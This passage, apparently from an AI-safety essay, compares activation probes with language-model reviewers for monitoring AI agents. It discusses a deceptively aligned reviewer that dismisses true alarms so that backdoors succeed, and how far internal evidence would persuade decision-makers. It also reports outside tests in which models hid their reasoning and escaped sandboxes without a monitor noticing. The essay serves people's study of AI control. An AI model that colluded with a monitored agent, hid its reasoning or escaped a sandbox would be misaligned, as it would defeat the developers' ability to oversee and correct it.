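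But the incident doesn't show that a probe would have done better than a reviewer. OpenAI says its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the breach, had it been running. If that is right, an ordinary reviewer would have been enough. The activity was missed because the monitoring wasn't running, and an unused probe would have missed it too.

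The incident is a reason to keep internal evidence as well as text. Activations are lost unless someone saves them or can run the model again. At 16 kilobytes per token, one layer's activations for a transcript of a million tokens take about 16 gigabytes. A probe's scores for the same transcript, at four bytes each, take about 4 megabytes. A developer could keep the scores for every agent and the full activations only where the scores are high, but a probe built later could then be used only on the cases that the first probe had scored high.

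### A reviewer that dismisses true alarms

Putting a probe first does not remove the risk of a deceptively aligned reviewer. In the example above, a reviewer whose goal is for backdoors to succeed could dismiss all 90 true alarms and pass on 100 false ones. If the agents had done nothing wrong, an honest reviewer would also pass on about 100 false alarms and no true ones. The people who receive these alarms can't tell the two situations apart, and may conclude that the probe is unreliable.

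However, the probe makes it much easier to check the reviewer. Only one action in 10,000 is bad, so people who read 300 random actions have about a 3% chance of seeing a bad one. Among the alarms that this reviewer dismissed, nearly one in a hundred was raised by a bad action, so a random 300 of those would include at least one such alarm about 94% of the time. This works only if the people can recognise the backdoor. It also works badly against a reviewer that dismisses a single important alarm and judges the rest honestly, because the sample would include that alarm only about 3% of the time.

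Developers can also limit the reviewer's power to overrule the probe. Anthropic's second stage does this to some extent by giving the probe and the classifier nearly equal weight in a combined score. If the probe gives the highest possible score and the classifier gives the lowest, the combined score is still near the middle of the scale. Another option is to send the cases with the probe's very highest scores straight to a person. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 40 of the 100 bad actions and flags one good action in 10,000. People would then read 140 extra cases, and no language model could dismiss them first.

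This second route seems worthwhile where one missed action, such as a change to the monitoring software, could do lasting harm. For the refund function, random checks on dismissed alarms are probably enough. A reviewer from another developer would also help, because it is less likely to share an aim with the target.

### Whether people would act on internal evidence

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that an alarm based on a model's internal states is unlikely to persuade a company to do anything drastic, such as withdrawing the model. He calls evidence "legible" if the relevant people can understand it and find it convincing. Suppose a detector indicates that an action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the harm would come about, even after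 an explanation. Greenblatt expects them not to act, even if strong theory and experiments support the detector. He expects the same if a deception probe gives higher scores whenever the model gets a fake opportunity to escape.

Internal methods still have several uses under this argument. They can help people find an input on which the model does something plainly bad, although a thorough enough search might make any model look misaligned. They can support one explanation of an incident over another, for example that an agent sabotaged research on purpose. Employees who do believe the evidence can take less demanding precautions. A company could also commit in advance, perhaps by a binding contract, to act if a detector gives a certain result.

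One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take the essay as a challenge to explain better to decision-makers what it means when a deception probe "is firing suspiciously". Better explanations would help, but decision-makers are often right to doubt a probe's alarm. In the example of a million actions, more than 99% of the alarms are false, so a manager who shut down the assistant in response to one would nearly always be acting on a false alarm. Alarms will be persuasive only if the probe has a much lower false-positive rate or independent evidence supports them.

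In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions of activations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to the faulty training examples behind the model's Russian replies, and people could read those examples. This fits Greenblatt's view that internal evidence can persuade when people can inspect something that supports it, though here the support was training data instead of behaviour.

A model that behaves well whenever anyone is watching is a harder case for Greenblatt, because a company that will act only on bad behaviour may have to wait until the model has done harm. Henry makes the related point, in favour of reading activations, that a model can defeat testing by behaving differently when watched, but that this does not obviously defeat a sensor inside it. Greenblatt accepts that once a model's harmful actions are too subtle for people to understand even with help, the model can take them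 without leaving convincing evidence.

So a developer should decide how to respond to a probe's alarms before relying on them. An alarm can justify holding back one change to the refund code, because a false alarm would delay the change by only an hour. It can't yet justify withdrawing the assistant unless the investigation that follows finds further evidence.

### How far internal methods could be relied on

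In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Nanda expected neither behavioural tests nor internal methods to give high confidence. Some researchers had argued that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in very capable systems, because such a system could fake any behaviour. Nanda replied that a weakness in behavioural tests doesn't make internal methods reliable. Present tools give an approximate and incomplete account of a network, so they may miss deception that is there.

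The Deception Team at FAR.AI makes a stronger case for internal methods but, like Nanda, would use them alongside reviewers, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda argues against the hope that internal methods could show that a model is not deceptive. FAR.AI's case mostly depends on the weaker hope that probes will catch some lies that a reviewer misses.

The later evidence supports Nanda on the strong hope. When a typical probe for hidden goals raises no alarm, it lowers a developer's suspicion only from 50% to 38%. The evidence on the weak hope has moved towards FAR.AI. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents in complex environments. Since then, Hollinsworth and colleagues have shown that probes can beat action-only reviewers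 at catching agents with a secret task. That is a good reason to run probes, though it doesn't settle whether they will work on an agent that has acquired its own aim.

### Outside assessments of monitoring

A company that relies on layers of monitors also has to persuade others that they work. Apollo Research, an AI safety evaluator, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI towards the embedded evaluations that monika_j and Hobbhahn propose. The first three of their six claims are:

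- **Coverage.** Monitors run wherever the company uses its models internally.
- **Capability.** If an agent started to operate outside the company's control, the monitors would detect it.
- **Trust.** The monitors are trusted.

These claims require different evidence. The Hugging Face incident was a failure of coverage, which an evaluator could have found by checking where the monitors were running. OpenAI and Anthropic already test capability with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. Those tests can't establish trust, because a deceptively aligned reviewer that recognised the attacks would pass. A linear probe with sound labels easily meets the standard for trust but may not be capable enough. A strong reviewer is more likely to be capable, but nobody yet knows how to show that it can be trusted.

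Monitoring is also getting harder. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that methods for overseeing AI systems were likely to become less effective, and Taylor and colleagues have since tracked this in tests of models before release. Some of their figures appear in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

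The institute also had models try to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. A newer model, which the institute calls only DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of the attempts it carried out. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

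These results weaken the case for relying on reviewers alone. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing anything down, even an honest reviewer may have too little text to judge. A probe reads the activations where that work happens, so it could become more useful as the text becomes less informative. But the institute's escape test did not include probes, and a probe trained on lies might not recognise an escape plan.

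Developers would do best to run both methods while models still write down much of their reasoning. Where that reasoning reveals what the assistant intended, developers can use it as a label to check the probe and learn which kinds of misconduct the probe misses. They will have far fewer such labels if they wait until the reasoning is no longer informative. The labels won't cover intentions the assistant never writes down, so developers will also need planted cases and agents whose later actions reveal what they were doing.
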